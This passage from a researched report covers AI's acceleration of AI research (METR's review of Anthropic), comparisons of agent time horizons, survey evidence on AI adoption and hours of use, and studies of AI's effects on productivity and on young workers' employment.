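Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its earlier pace, making in one year the progress that would previously have taken nearly two. The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. It could also mean that other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

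Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He writes that one could argue from the public models alone that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. Kwa's calculation gave a similar figure, 1.77, but both numbers are so uncertain that the match may be a coincidence. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, but it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It had no comparison group, such as a similar company working without AI, so the 80% is a judgment by people who saw the internal evidence.

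Outsiders can't check most of that evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed more than half of what METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

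METR accepted no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models for the work. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic canceled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its *Review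 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

A doubled pace on the index doesn't necessarily mean a doubled pace elsewhere, because the index covers well-specified tasks and Anthropic's models are close to the top scores on many of its benchmarks. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers reported "signs of life".

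### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks success rates inside the companies undermine the best-known forecasts of AI progress. Naam estimated the length of task that agents at OpenAI and Google complete 80% of the time, then compared it with two kinds of projection. One converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR time horizon. The other comes from AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years.

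| Projection at 80% success | Multiple of OpenAI's internal figure | Multiple of Google's internal figure |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from the index, same models | 33 | 41 |
| Original AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Converted from the index, best model on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The last row corresponds to a projected horizon of 26.7 hours, which puts the internal figures at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than either projection did.

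OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Drawing METR's curve through the two length bands, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as their midpoints, gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes and has hardly grown. But the 50% horizon has more than doubled, with a doubling time of about five months, not very far from METR's 3.6 months. So Naam's conclusion that growth is slow depends heavily on the choice of 80%. Both 80% figures are also extrapolated to tasks much shorter than two hours, and changes in what researchers delegate could have affected every number in the table.

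Naam considers three objections. The first, that the index may not be the right basis for the comparison, is a serious problem for his largest ratios. On METR's new tasks, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success, and an 80% horizon is always shorter. It was a quarter of the 50% horizon in the worked example earlier, and about a fourteenth in METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Those proportions would put the best public model's 80% horizon at about 2 to 7 hours, or roughly 9 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Much of the ratio of 133 therefore probably comes from the conversion. The comparison with AI 2027 doesn't use the index, but it tests a forecast rather than a measurement.

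Some of the tasks that researchers delegate may also be impossible, at least as described. An experiment may need data that doesn't exist, or a bug may be in a system that the agent can't reach. Such tasks especially affect an 80% horizon, because they use up much of the 20% failure rate it allows. Nobody has published the real share of impossible tasks, but if it were 15% in both of OpenAI's length bands, the October horizon on the remaining tasks would be about 34 minutes at 80%, twice the figure for all tasks, and 3.5 hours at 50%. This would narrow the gap but not close it.

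The last objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and he argues that it should release them. Among public models, though, Anthropic's lead is too small to explain the gap. Claude Fable 5.2 scored five points above GPT-6 Astra on the index, which corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon at Epoch AI's original ratio. Anthropic's unreleased models could be further ahead.

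The two kinds of horizon may also be based on different people's working times. METR times contractors who are new to a project. If OpenAI's classifier instead estimates the time for a researcher who knows the code, a task it rates at two hours could easily be a four-hour task by METR's standard.

At 50% success, where no conversion from the index is needed, METR's 27 hours is still about 12 times the 2.2 hours from OpenAI's data. The best agents therefore probably do much worse on ordinary research work than on benchmark tasks of the same nominal length, though the ratio is very uncertain.

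AI companies can use an agent heavily even if its 80% horizon is short, because an agent that often fails can still save time. If an agent succeeds on 46% of three-hour tasks, and a researcher spends 20 minutes setting up and checking each one and redoes every failure by hand, the average time per task is 20 + 0.54 × 180, or about 117 minutes. That saves about a third of the time, as long as the failures are easy to spot.

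## How many people and firms use AI, and how much

Generative AI, which includes chatbots and coding agents, produces text, images, audio or video on request. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45% of American workers used it in their jobs in May 2026. But according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, AI assisted only 6.3% of work hours that spring. The first figure measures adoption, the share of people or firms that use AI at all, and the second measures intensity, how much of their work they do with it.

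### Four kinds of evidence

Surveys of people are the best guide to how many workers use AI. The figures above come from the Real-Time Population Survey, which reaches about 5,000 American adults aged 18 to 64 each quarter. Its respondents join online, but its results on employment, hours and earnings closely match those of government surveys. People can report only the AI use they notice, so they may leave out AI inside other products, such as automatic writing suggestions. They also have to estimate how many hours they spend using AI.

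In surveys of whether firms have adopted AI, a firm that wrote one advertisement with a chatbot counts the same as one that rebuilt its software with agents. The person who answers also may not know whether colleagues use AI. In late 2025, 10% to 11% of respondents to the main US government survey said they didn't know whether their firm used it (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*).

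Payment and usage records don't depend on anyone's memory, but they cover only one company's customers. AI companies' chat logs contain nothing about people who don't use AI, and they usually lack the user's occupation. In one analysis, more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fell under "Edit written materials or documents", a task in the official job descriptions of only 2.4% of workers. Bick and colleagues point out that most people edit as part of a larger task, such as drafting a legal document. Different records can also give different impressions of the same trend. In one set of payment data, fewer than 6% of businesses used platforms associated with open models, while open models were quickly gaining share on services that route requests between models. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, note that these routing services tend to have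 unusually sophisticated and heavy users.

Revenue shows what customers will pay for, but it leaves out free use and depends on price as well as quantity. If the price of a token halves and customers buy twice as many, revenue doesn't change even though use has doubled.

### Why surveys of firms disagree

Recent estimates of the share of firms using AI differ by more than a factor of ten, according to *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). Its survey of almost 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia found that 69% of firms used AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that the bureau found 18% in the same months.

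| Survey | Period | Counted by | Using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | firms | 18% |
| US Census Bureau | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | employment | 32% |
| EU statistical agencies, firms with 10 or more people | early 2025 | firms | 20% |
| Executives, four countries | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | employment | 69% |
| Executives, US only | Nov 2025 | employment | 78% |

Some of the gap comes from weighting. Suppose one firm of 910 people uses AI and nine firms of 10 people each do not. Adoption is then 10% of firms but 91% of employment, because 910 of the 1,000 workers are at the firm that uses AI. If only 400 of those 910 people use AI themselves, a survey of workers at all ten firms would find 40% adoption.

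In the US, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms but account for 56% of employment, and they are the most likely to use AI. Weighting by employment raises the Census figure for AI use from 18% to 32%, still far below 78%.

The choice of firms also affects the results. Firms with at least 250 employees made up 27% of the US executive sample but only about 2% of the Census responses. Removing the weights from the executive survey lowers its US figure only to 69%, because large firms remain overrepresented among those who answered (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026, *Mind the Gap*).

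Question wording also has a large effect. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. The share saying yes rose from about 5.7% to 9.6% in the year to September 2025. On 17 November the bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the share rose to 17% (Grundy and Breaux, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). Yotzov and colleagues gave executives a list of technologies that included robotics and autonomous vehicles. A list reminds people of uses they might not think of as AI. Only 41% of the firms in that survey reported using language models to generate text.

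Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior executives know more about their firms' use of AI than the people who answer the Census survey. That may explain some of the difference in the US, but it is a weaker explanation for Germany. The EU survey there also lists specific technologies and goes to the people responsible for computing, yet it put AI use at 26%, compared with 65% in the survey of German executives. *Mind the Gap* suggests that the executives may have confused their firm's AI use with their own, which they were asked about first. Allen adds that senior leaders may feel pressure to report that they use AI. A weakness of the Census survey is its response rate of about 10%, although it still received some 117,000 responses.

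The Census figure is the best available estimate of the share of all US firms that use AI, though it is probably too low. *Mind the Gap* estimates that about 34% of US firms would have reported using AI in early 2025 if they had been asked the EU's questions. The Census figure has risen slowly. It stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*, and was just over 21% in the second quarter, according to a government paper cited by TechInformed.

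Even within one survey, the share of firms using AI depends on what counts as use. The Census researchers found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function. Some employees evidently start using AI before their employer formally adopts it.

### Hours of use

The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

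| Executives' own weekly use | Share |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| Up to 1 hour | 41% |
| 1 to 5 hours | 24% |
| More than 5 hours | 7% |

Use is rising from this low base. In the UK, the average went from 0.9 to 1.4 hours in less than a year. American employees reported about 1.8 hours in December 2025.

The Real-Time Population Survey implies somewhat heavier use. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers had used generative AI for their job in the past week, and workers used it during 6.3% of all work hours. If these users work typical hours, they spend about 16% of their working time with AI, or a little over six hours of a 40-hour week. The average across all workers, including those who don't use AI, is about two and a half hours.

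The share of work hours spent using AI has grown by about half since late 2024, when it was 4.1%. Most of the growth came from new users. Bick and colleagues found that the time each user spent using AI at work stayed roughly flat, while the share of workers who used it in a given week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%.

Many people who use AI do so only occasionally. In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for their job, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. A Gallup poll in February 2026 found that half of US employees used AI at work at least sometimes, and 28% used it daily or several times a week, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. Firms also tend to use AI for only a few business functions. The Census researchers asked about 15 functions, and 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer, most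 often sales and marketing.

Hours are becoming a poorer measure of AI use as agents improve. People may count only the minutes they spend on an agent and not the hours it works alone, as in METR's second trial. At OpenAI, the hours agents work alone already add up to several working days per researcher per day.

### Differences by occupation, sector and country

Occupations differ much more than the averages suggest. These shares of workers using generative AI combine four survey rounds between August 2025 and May 2026:

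| Occupation | Share using AI at work |
|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | 87% |
| Computer programmers | 81% |
| Chief executives | 80% |
| Licensed practical and vocational nurses | 10% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 8% |
| Animal caretakers | 5% |

Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers use AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% use it in only about one in six. AI use did not exceed 70% for any individual task they measured. So people who do nearly the same work often differ in whether they use AI for it, even when their employer pays for the tools. *Who Uses AI (and How)?* (Imas, 2026) cites a study of 500 firms in which only about half of the engineers had started using AI coding tools 18 months after their company bought licenses.

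Finance and professional services lead among the large sectors. In November 2025, 63% of workers in finance and 62% in professional services used generative AI at work. In the Census survey, which counts firms, about 30% of finance firms and 33% of professional services firms used AI. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the share was 50% to 60%.

American workers use AI more than European workers do. In early 2026, 43% of US workers used generative AI in their jobs, compared with an average of 32% in six European countries, where the share ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in the UK. The gap in time spent using AI was wider. Americans used it for 5.2% of their work hours, roughly double the share in the UK, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than triple the share in Germany, France and Italy.

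Firms' use of AI also varies a good deal within Europe. More than 35% of firms in Denmark, Finland and Sweden used AI in early 2025, but fewer than 10% did in Poland, Romania and Greece. The countries that started ahead have mostly extended their lead. Across the EU, the share of firms using AI was 8% in 2021, about the same in 2023, 14% in 2024 and 20% in 2025.

*Mind the Gap* attributes 55% of the transatlantic gap in workers' AI use to differences in the mix of people, jobs and firms. Differences in whether employers encourage workers to use AI account for nearly all of the rest. This is a statistical association, and some employers may encourage AI use because their staff already find it useful.

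### Users and revenue

More than a billion people worldwide use AI. In the US, 62% of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in May 2026. 55% used it outside work, and 45% of workers used it on the job. AI companies' user counts are harder to interpret because one person may have several accounts and use several competing products.

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026 and had hardly changed in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Annualized revenue usually means a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. OpenAI says its revenue is growing rapidly. In the third quarter, it took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). That is an average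 rate of $40 billion a year. If both figures are right, OpenAI's revenue grew quickly during the summer and then slowed.

In September, many news reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that someone had adjusted this figure upward to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, and the cloud company keeps $20. The model's developer can report $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, or just the $80 it receives. The first method makes the developer look 25% larger for the same sale. A ranking of OpenAI and Anthropic by revenue therefore means little unless both figures use the same method.

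AI companies' revenue can grow quickly even while firms outside the technology industry use AI only lightly. Carollo and colleagues found that companies making AI models already account for a noticeable share of the US software industry's output, although most firms use AI little or not at all.

### Compared with computers and the internet

Generative AI has spread faster than personal computers or the internet did at a similar age. In the first national survey, 39.4% of American adults under 65 used it about two years after ChatGPT's release. The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported that only 20% used the internet after two years, or personal computers after three. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found a smaller difference at work, where AI spread about as fast as the personal computer had. The same researchers later estimated overall use at 45% in late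 2024 and 54.6% in 2025.

The researchers modeled their question about AI at work on the government's earlier question about computers, which makes the comparison fairer. They counted each technology's age from its first mass-market product, which for AI was ChatGPT. Developers had been able to use GPT-3 since 2020, and counting from then would double AI's age at the time of the first survey and remove much of its lead.

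AI was also easier to start using than the personal computer. In the early 1980s, a household that wanted a computer had to buy an expensive machine, whereas most people could try ChatGPT for free on a device they already owned. Someone who tries it just once a month still counts as a user, so fast adoption doesn't show that AI has changed people's work as much as computers had after the same number of years.

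### The speeds side by side

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | to November 2026 | about 10 times | none |
| OpenAI's quarterly revenue | third quarter, 2025 to 2026 | almost 3 times | none fixed |
| US firms using AI in production | year to September 2025 | 1.7 times | 100% |
| US work hours assisted by AI | late 2024 to spring 2026 | about 1.3 times | 100% |
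| US workers using AI in a given week | summer 2024 to spring 2026 | about 1.2 times | 100% |

The growth rates in the first and last rows aren't directly comparable, because the share of workers who use AI can't exceed 100%, while a time horizon can keep doubling. If 45% of workers use AI, that share can grow by a factor of 2.2 at most, however much the models improve. The eightfold difference between the rows therefore doesn't mean that capability grows eight times as fast as use.

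Odds, which METR uses for success rates, are one way to allow for the 100% ceiling. The odds that a worker used AI in a given week, meaning users divided by non-users, rose from 0.39 to 0.64 in 21 months, or about a third per year. That is still slow, even though odds have no upper limit. The ceiling had even less effect on the share of work hours spent using AI. At 6.3%, that share could double almost four times before reaching 100%, so its slow growth reflects how people use AI.

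But the time horizon and hours of use still measure different things. The time horizon describes the best model, while the survey averages over everyone, including people who use older models or none. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) also points out that a time horizon measures what is technically feasible, whether or not it is worth the cost. A longer horizon could reduce the hours people spend with AI if they hand over whole tasks instead of working through them in a chat.

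The amount of work AI completes would be better to compare with the horizon, because it has no ceiling and includes agents working alone, but nobody measures it for the whole economy. Revenue is the closest substitute, and it has grown much faster than the number of users. This fits the evidence that a small group of heavy users accounts for much of the growth, though price changes and sales to new countries also affect revenue.

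Comparisons that use the same measure are safer, such as AI against the internet at the same age, or American against German workers in the same month. It is also fair to measure the time between when a model could do a task and when most people doing that task began to use AI for it. ChatGPT could summarize a technical document in 2022. About three years later, reading documents for technical information was the task for which the largest share of workers used AI, at 61%.

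## Effects on productivity and jobs so far

Adoption surveys measure how many hours people spend using AI, but not how much more they get done in that time. The best evidence on productivity comes from studies in which a company gave an AI tool to only some of its workers, or to some earlier than others. Most of these studies found sizeable gains on particular kinds of work. Those gains have been much harder to find in pay records and national statistics.

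### Experiments in workplaces

One of the earliest large studies, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, followed 5,172 customer support agents at a large software company. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. Hazan (2026), in *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?*, reports that the assistant raised issues resolved per hour by 14%. New and less skilled agents improved by 35%, while the most experienced gained little or nothing, perhaps because the assistant mostly passed on what the best agents already knew.

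The review *AI and jobs* (2025) describes trials by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large manufacturer. Those who used GitHub Copilot, which then mainly suggested the next few lines of code, completed 26% more tasks per week. Less experienced developers again gained more. Part of the gain may not be real, because task counts also rise when developers split their work into smaller tasks.

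| Work | Participants | AI (all older models) | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 5,172 agents at one firm | assistant from before ChatGPT | 14% more issues resolved per hour |
| Programming | 4,867 developers at three firms | early GitHub Copilot | 26% more tasks per week |
| Consulting | 758 consultants at one firm | GPT-4 | 12% more tasks, done 25% faster |

The Boston Consulting Group consultants also produced better work with GPT-4 on tasks that suited it. On a task beyond its abilities, those who used it were less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it.

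Ordinary office work changed less. In a randomized trial of over 6,000 workers at 56 firms, Microsoft gave some of them a version of Copilot built into their email, documents and meetings. According to *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), those with Copilot spent less time on email while replying to as many conversations as their colleagues, and somewhat sooner. The paper also suggests that AI meeting summaries may lead workers to hold more meetings. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), which covers 66 firms, notes that workers without Copilot could still use ChatGPT. The trial therefore measured the benefit of one more AI tool, which is probably smaller than the benefit of AI as a whole.

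Gains also tend to be smaller in everyday work than in laboratory experiments. In the web-server experiment mentioned earlier, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), AI made programmers about 2.3 times as fast. If that gain applied to 37% of a developer's working time and nothing else changed, total output would rise by 26%, the same as in the company trials. The match proves little, but it is plausible that developers spend well under half their time on that sort of coding. In METR's trial, AI slowed developers down on code they knew very well, so even the direction of the effect can depend on the setting.

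Few experiments have tested agents, and long ones are hard to run once a company likes the tool. In August 2024, Alibaba ran a trial of a customer-service agent with 647 workers, some of whom supervised it while it handled suitable chats. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports that the trial lasted 17 days. The next day Alibaba began giving the system to everyone, so there was no comparison group left for measuring longer-term effects.

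### From one task to a whole economy

A large gain on some tasks can still add up to very little. Suppose a person works *H* hours a week, uses AI for *h* of them and gets *m* times as much done in those hours. Total output then rises by

(*h*/*H*) × (*m* − 1)

If AI makes someone 50% more productive for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, their weekly output rises by (1.5/40) × 0.5, or about 1.9%, which is equivalent to working an extra 45 minutes.

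| Weekly hours with AI (of 40) | 1.25 times as productive | 1.5 times | 3 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (executives' average) | 0.9% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 34% |
| 2.5 (roughly the average US worker) | 1.6% | 3.1% | 12.5% | 56% |
| 6.4 (roughly the average US worker who uses AI) | 4% | 8% | 32% | 144% |

The workplace experiments suggest that the two left-hand columns apply to chatbots and older coding tools. The right-hand column is closer to what agents might do, since someone can spend an hour directing them and get back many hours of work. Total gains could therefore be large, but at present levels of use that would require much bigger gains per hour than these studies measured.

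The table shows a one-time increase compared with having no AI, while growth depends on how fast that increase gets bigger. If people are 1.5 times as productive in AI-assisted hours, the rise in those hours from 4.1% to 6.3% of US working time added about 1.1% to output over a year and a half, or roughly 0.7 percentage points a year. That would matter a great deal if it lasted, but productivity growth often changes by that much from year to year for other reasons.

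The true figure could be smaller. Hazan cites a study by the software company Workday in which people spent 37% to 40% of the time AI supposedly saved them on checking and correcting its output. Subtracting 40% from the 45 minutes leaves 27 minutes, which lowers the gain from 1.9% to 1.1%. Saved time also raises output only if somebody needs the extra work, and writing an email faster doesn't necessarily bring in another sale. The figure could also be larger, because AI use is most common in well-paid occupations, where an hour of work tends to count for more in the national accounts.

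### What firms report

Most executives have noticed no effect. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 90% said AI had not changed employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not changed sales per employee. They expect more from the next three years:

| Expected effect over three years | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Productivity, four countries | up 1.4% |
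| Productivity, US firms only | up 2.25% |
| Output, four countries | up 0.8% |
| Employment, executives' view | down 0.7% |
| Employment, US employees' view | up 0.5% |

The US forecast comes to about 0.75% a year, close to the 0.7 points in the calculation above. A 0.7% cut in employment by 2028 would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries. Firms could make most of this cut by not replacing staff who leave.

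"No effect" in this survey probably means "too small to notice". Sales per employee can easily change by several percent in a year because of prices or demand, so few executives could pick out a 1% or 2% gain from AI. Firms increasingly credit AI when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), but they may overstate its effect because they have good reason to sound up to date.

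### Pay and hours in Denmark

Administrative records don't rely on anyone's impression. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations that AI seemed likely to affect early, including software development, accounting, journalism and teaching. The researchers linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's pay, hours and occupation through December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

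Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels:

effect of AI = (change for people who use it) − (change for similar people who don't)

This removes any fixed advantage the users had, such as greater ability. It works only if both groups would have changed in the same way without AI, so Humlum and Vestergaard also checked that the two groups' pay had moved together before ChatGPT.

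The estimates of the effects on pay and hours were close to zero and precise enough to rule out an average effect above 2%. This held for people who used chatbots daily, for those who said they had become much more productive, and in each of the 11 occupations. Workplaces that encouraged AI use did not hire, lay off or pay people differently from other workplaces.

Work inside those firms did change. Among workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% had used one at work and 7% did so daily. Where employers encouraged use, bought a company chatbot and offered training, 93% had used one at work, 28% did so daily, and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. AI also created new tasks, about 35% of which involved checking its output or complying with rules about it. Many teachers reported having to detect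 homework written by AI.

These findings are weaker evidence on productivity than on pay. The researchers had no company accounts from after 2022, so they couldn't test whether firms that adopted AI produced more. Employees who get more done don't necessarily earn more, since the gain may go to the employer or to customers. The comparison also understates any effect that reaches both users and non-users, and many of the workplaces that didn't encourage AI still had plenty of users. The records end before most workers had access to agents.

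### Productivity in the national statistics

The best recent summary for the US is the Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo and colleagues, published on 12 November 2026 and mostly written in June. They find that AI's effects on overall productivity growth "appear to be small so far". Productivity has grown faster in recent years, but they attribute this mainly to causes that came before generative AI was widely used.

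The timing supports that view. *Understanding AI and Productivity*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organization, puts productivity growth at about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, faster than in the 2010s. ChatGPT came out several months into that period, and AI investment was still small relative to the economy. Americans had also been starting more businesses and changing jobs more often since the pandemic, which can raise productivity by moving people into better-run firms.

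The size of the productivity increase doesn't settle whether AI contributed to it. Hazan cites an estimate by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that, two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, productivity was about 1.9 percentage points above its pre-pandemic trend. AI could produce a gain of that size if workers used it for 6.3% of their hours and were 30% more productive during those hours, an improvement within the range found in experiments. So AI may well be contributing by now, even if it didn't start the acceleration. Total growth would look much the same if the boost from new businesses has faded while the boost from AI has grown.

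Hazan's review also includes an estimate that software and AI accounted for half of US productivity growth between 2017 and 2024. This shows little about generative AI, because the estimate includes ordinary software and most of the period came before ChatGPT.

### The information sector

If AI is raising productivity, the effect should appear early in industries that use it heavily. The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) compares output per worker in publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing with that of the whole US economy.

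| Growth in output per worker | Information sector | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | 13.70% | 2.17% |
| Average per year, 2010 to 2026 | 7.68% | 1.22% |

The sector employs only 1.8% of workers but accounts for roughly 7% of output, because each of its workers produces about four times as much as the average worker. Its growth above its own average added about 0.4 percentage points to growth in the whole economy, nearly half of the difference between the economy's recent growth and its long-run average. The 0.4-point figure is rough because inflation-adjusted output doesn't add up exactly across industries.

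It is much less clear that workers using AI caused the jump. The sector includes data centers, which companies have been building and filling with expensive equipment. More equipment per employee raises output per employee even if those employees don't use AI. The sector also sells computing to AI companies, so some of its growth reflects demand for AI rather than better ways of working. Technology firms that hired too many people during the pandemic could raise output per worker by laying off staff. Industries that were already changing quickly may also have been the first to adopt AI, in which case AI use and productivity would rise together without one causing the other.

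Researchers have had trouble separating these explanations even with many industries to compare. Highfill and Samuels, in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, found a link between AI and higher productivity in their main analysis of US government data, but the link became less robust when they changed their assumption about when AI became widespread.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

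Total employment shows no sign of widespread losses to AI, but young people in some occupations have fared worse than others. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time US workers each month in records from the payroll company ADP. It ranked occupations in five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could in principle do or speed up. Exposure doesn't show whether a particular employer uses AI.

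Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among older workers, and employment across the whole sample rose by 6%.

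The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs, rather than letting them go at a higher rate. Starting pay hardly differs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the effect of AI on jobs depends on how it is used. They used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude to distinguish occupations where it mostly does tasks by itself from those where it mostly helps people with them. Employment of young workers declined in the first kind of occupation, and the relationship between this kind of AI use and employment weakened steadily with age. This is the study's best evidence for an effect of AI, because other causes, such as higher interest rates, would not obviously produce that pattern. However, the records cover only one company's users, and the jobs in which people let AI work alone may be routine ones that were already declining.

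### Interest rates, the pandemic and other explanations

US interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and higher rates discourage hiring. To test this explanation, the researchers adjusted for how strongly each occupation had responded to past interest-rate changes. They also adjusted for other possible causes. The table shows employment growth for 22-to-25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed fifth.

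| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, though the measure comes from rate changes before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office jobs. Education explains about half. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. With all three adjustments, the gap is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

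Occupations exposed to AI did unusually well early in the pandemic, so some later decline was likely. Their relative position rose by about 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The decline had reversed the earlier gain by November 2022. The remaining 17 points or so came afterward and would not be expected from a simple correction of pandemic hiring.

For programmers, pandemic hiring is a more serious rival explanation, because technology firms expanded fast and then cut back in 2022 and 2023. A US tax change in 2022 also stopped companies from deducting the full cost of software development in the year they paid for it. Both could have reduced hiring of junior developers even without AI. But neither explains the wider pattern, which was about the same when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations and only slightly weaker when they left out technology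 firms.

The gap may be smaller nationally. From 2022 to 2024 it was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but 2.2 in a large government survey, whose margin of error included zero. The ADP customers in the sample are larger than the average firm, and more of their employees work in exposed occupations.

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't should be a more direct test than comparing occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers in exposed occupations in Denmark, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not account for it. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, yet total employment at firms using AI intensively is much the same as elsewhere. These findings count against the view that AI is replacing junior staff, but they aren't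 decisive, because a firm might delay hiring if it expects to use AI later, and the Danish data are two years old.

The early start of the decline also counts against that view. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites a study by Tucker, based on US government records, in which hiring of young people in exposed industries fell immediately after ChatGPT's release. Hardly any firms had changed how they worked by then, and some of the trend may have begun even earlier. A cause already present in 2022 could have started the gap, and AI could have widened it as use spread.

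Reviews of this research differ mostly in how much they conclude from it. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, says AI may be partly responsible for a difficult job market for graduates. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* considers claims of harm to particular groups premature. Carollo and colleagues see some effect on young workers and a few narrow occupations. AI seems more likely than not to have affected young people's hiring, but the payroll data are compatible with anything from a very small effect to one that explains most of the gap.

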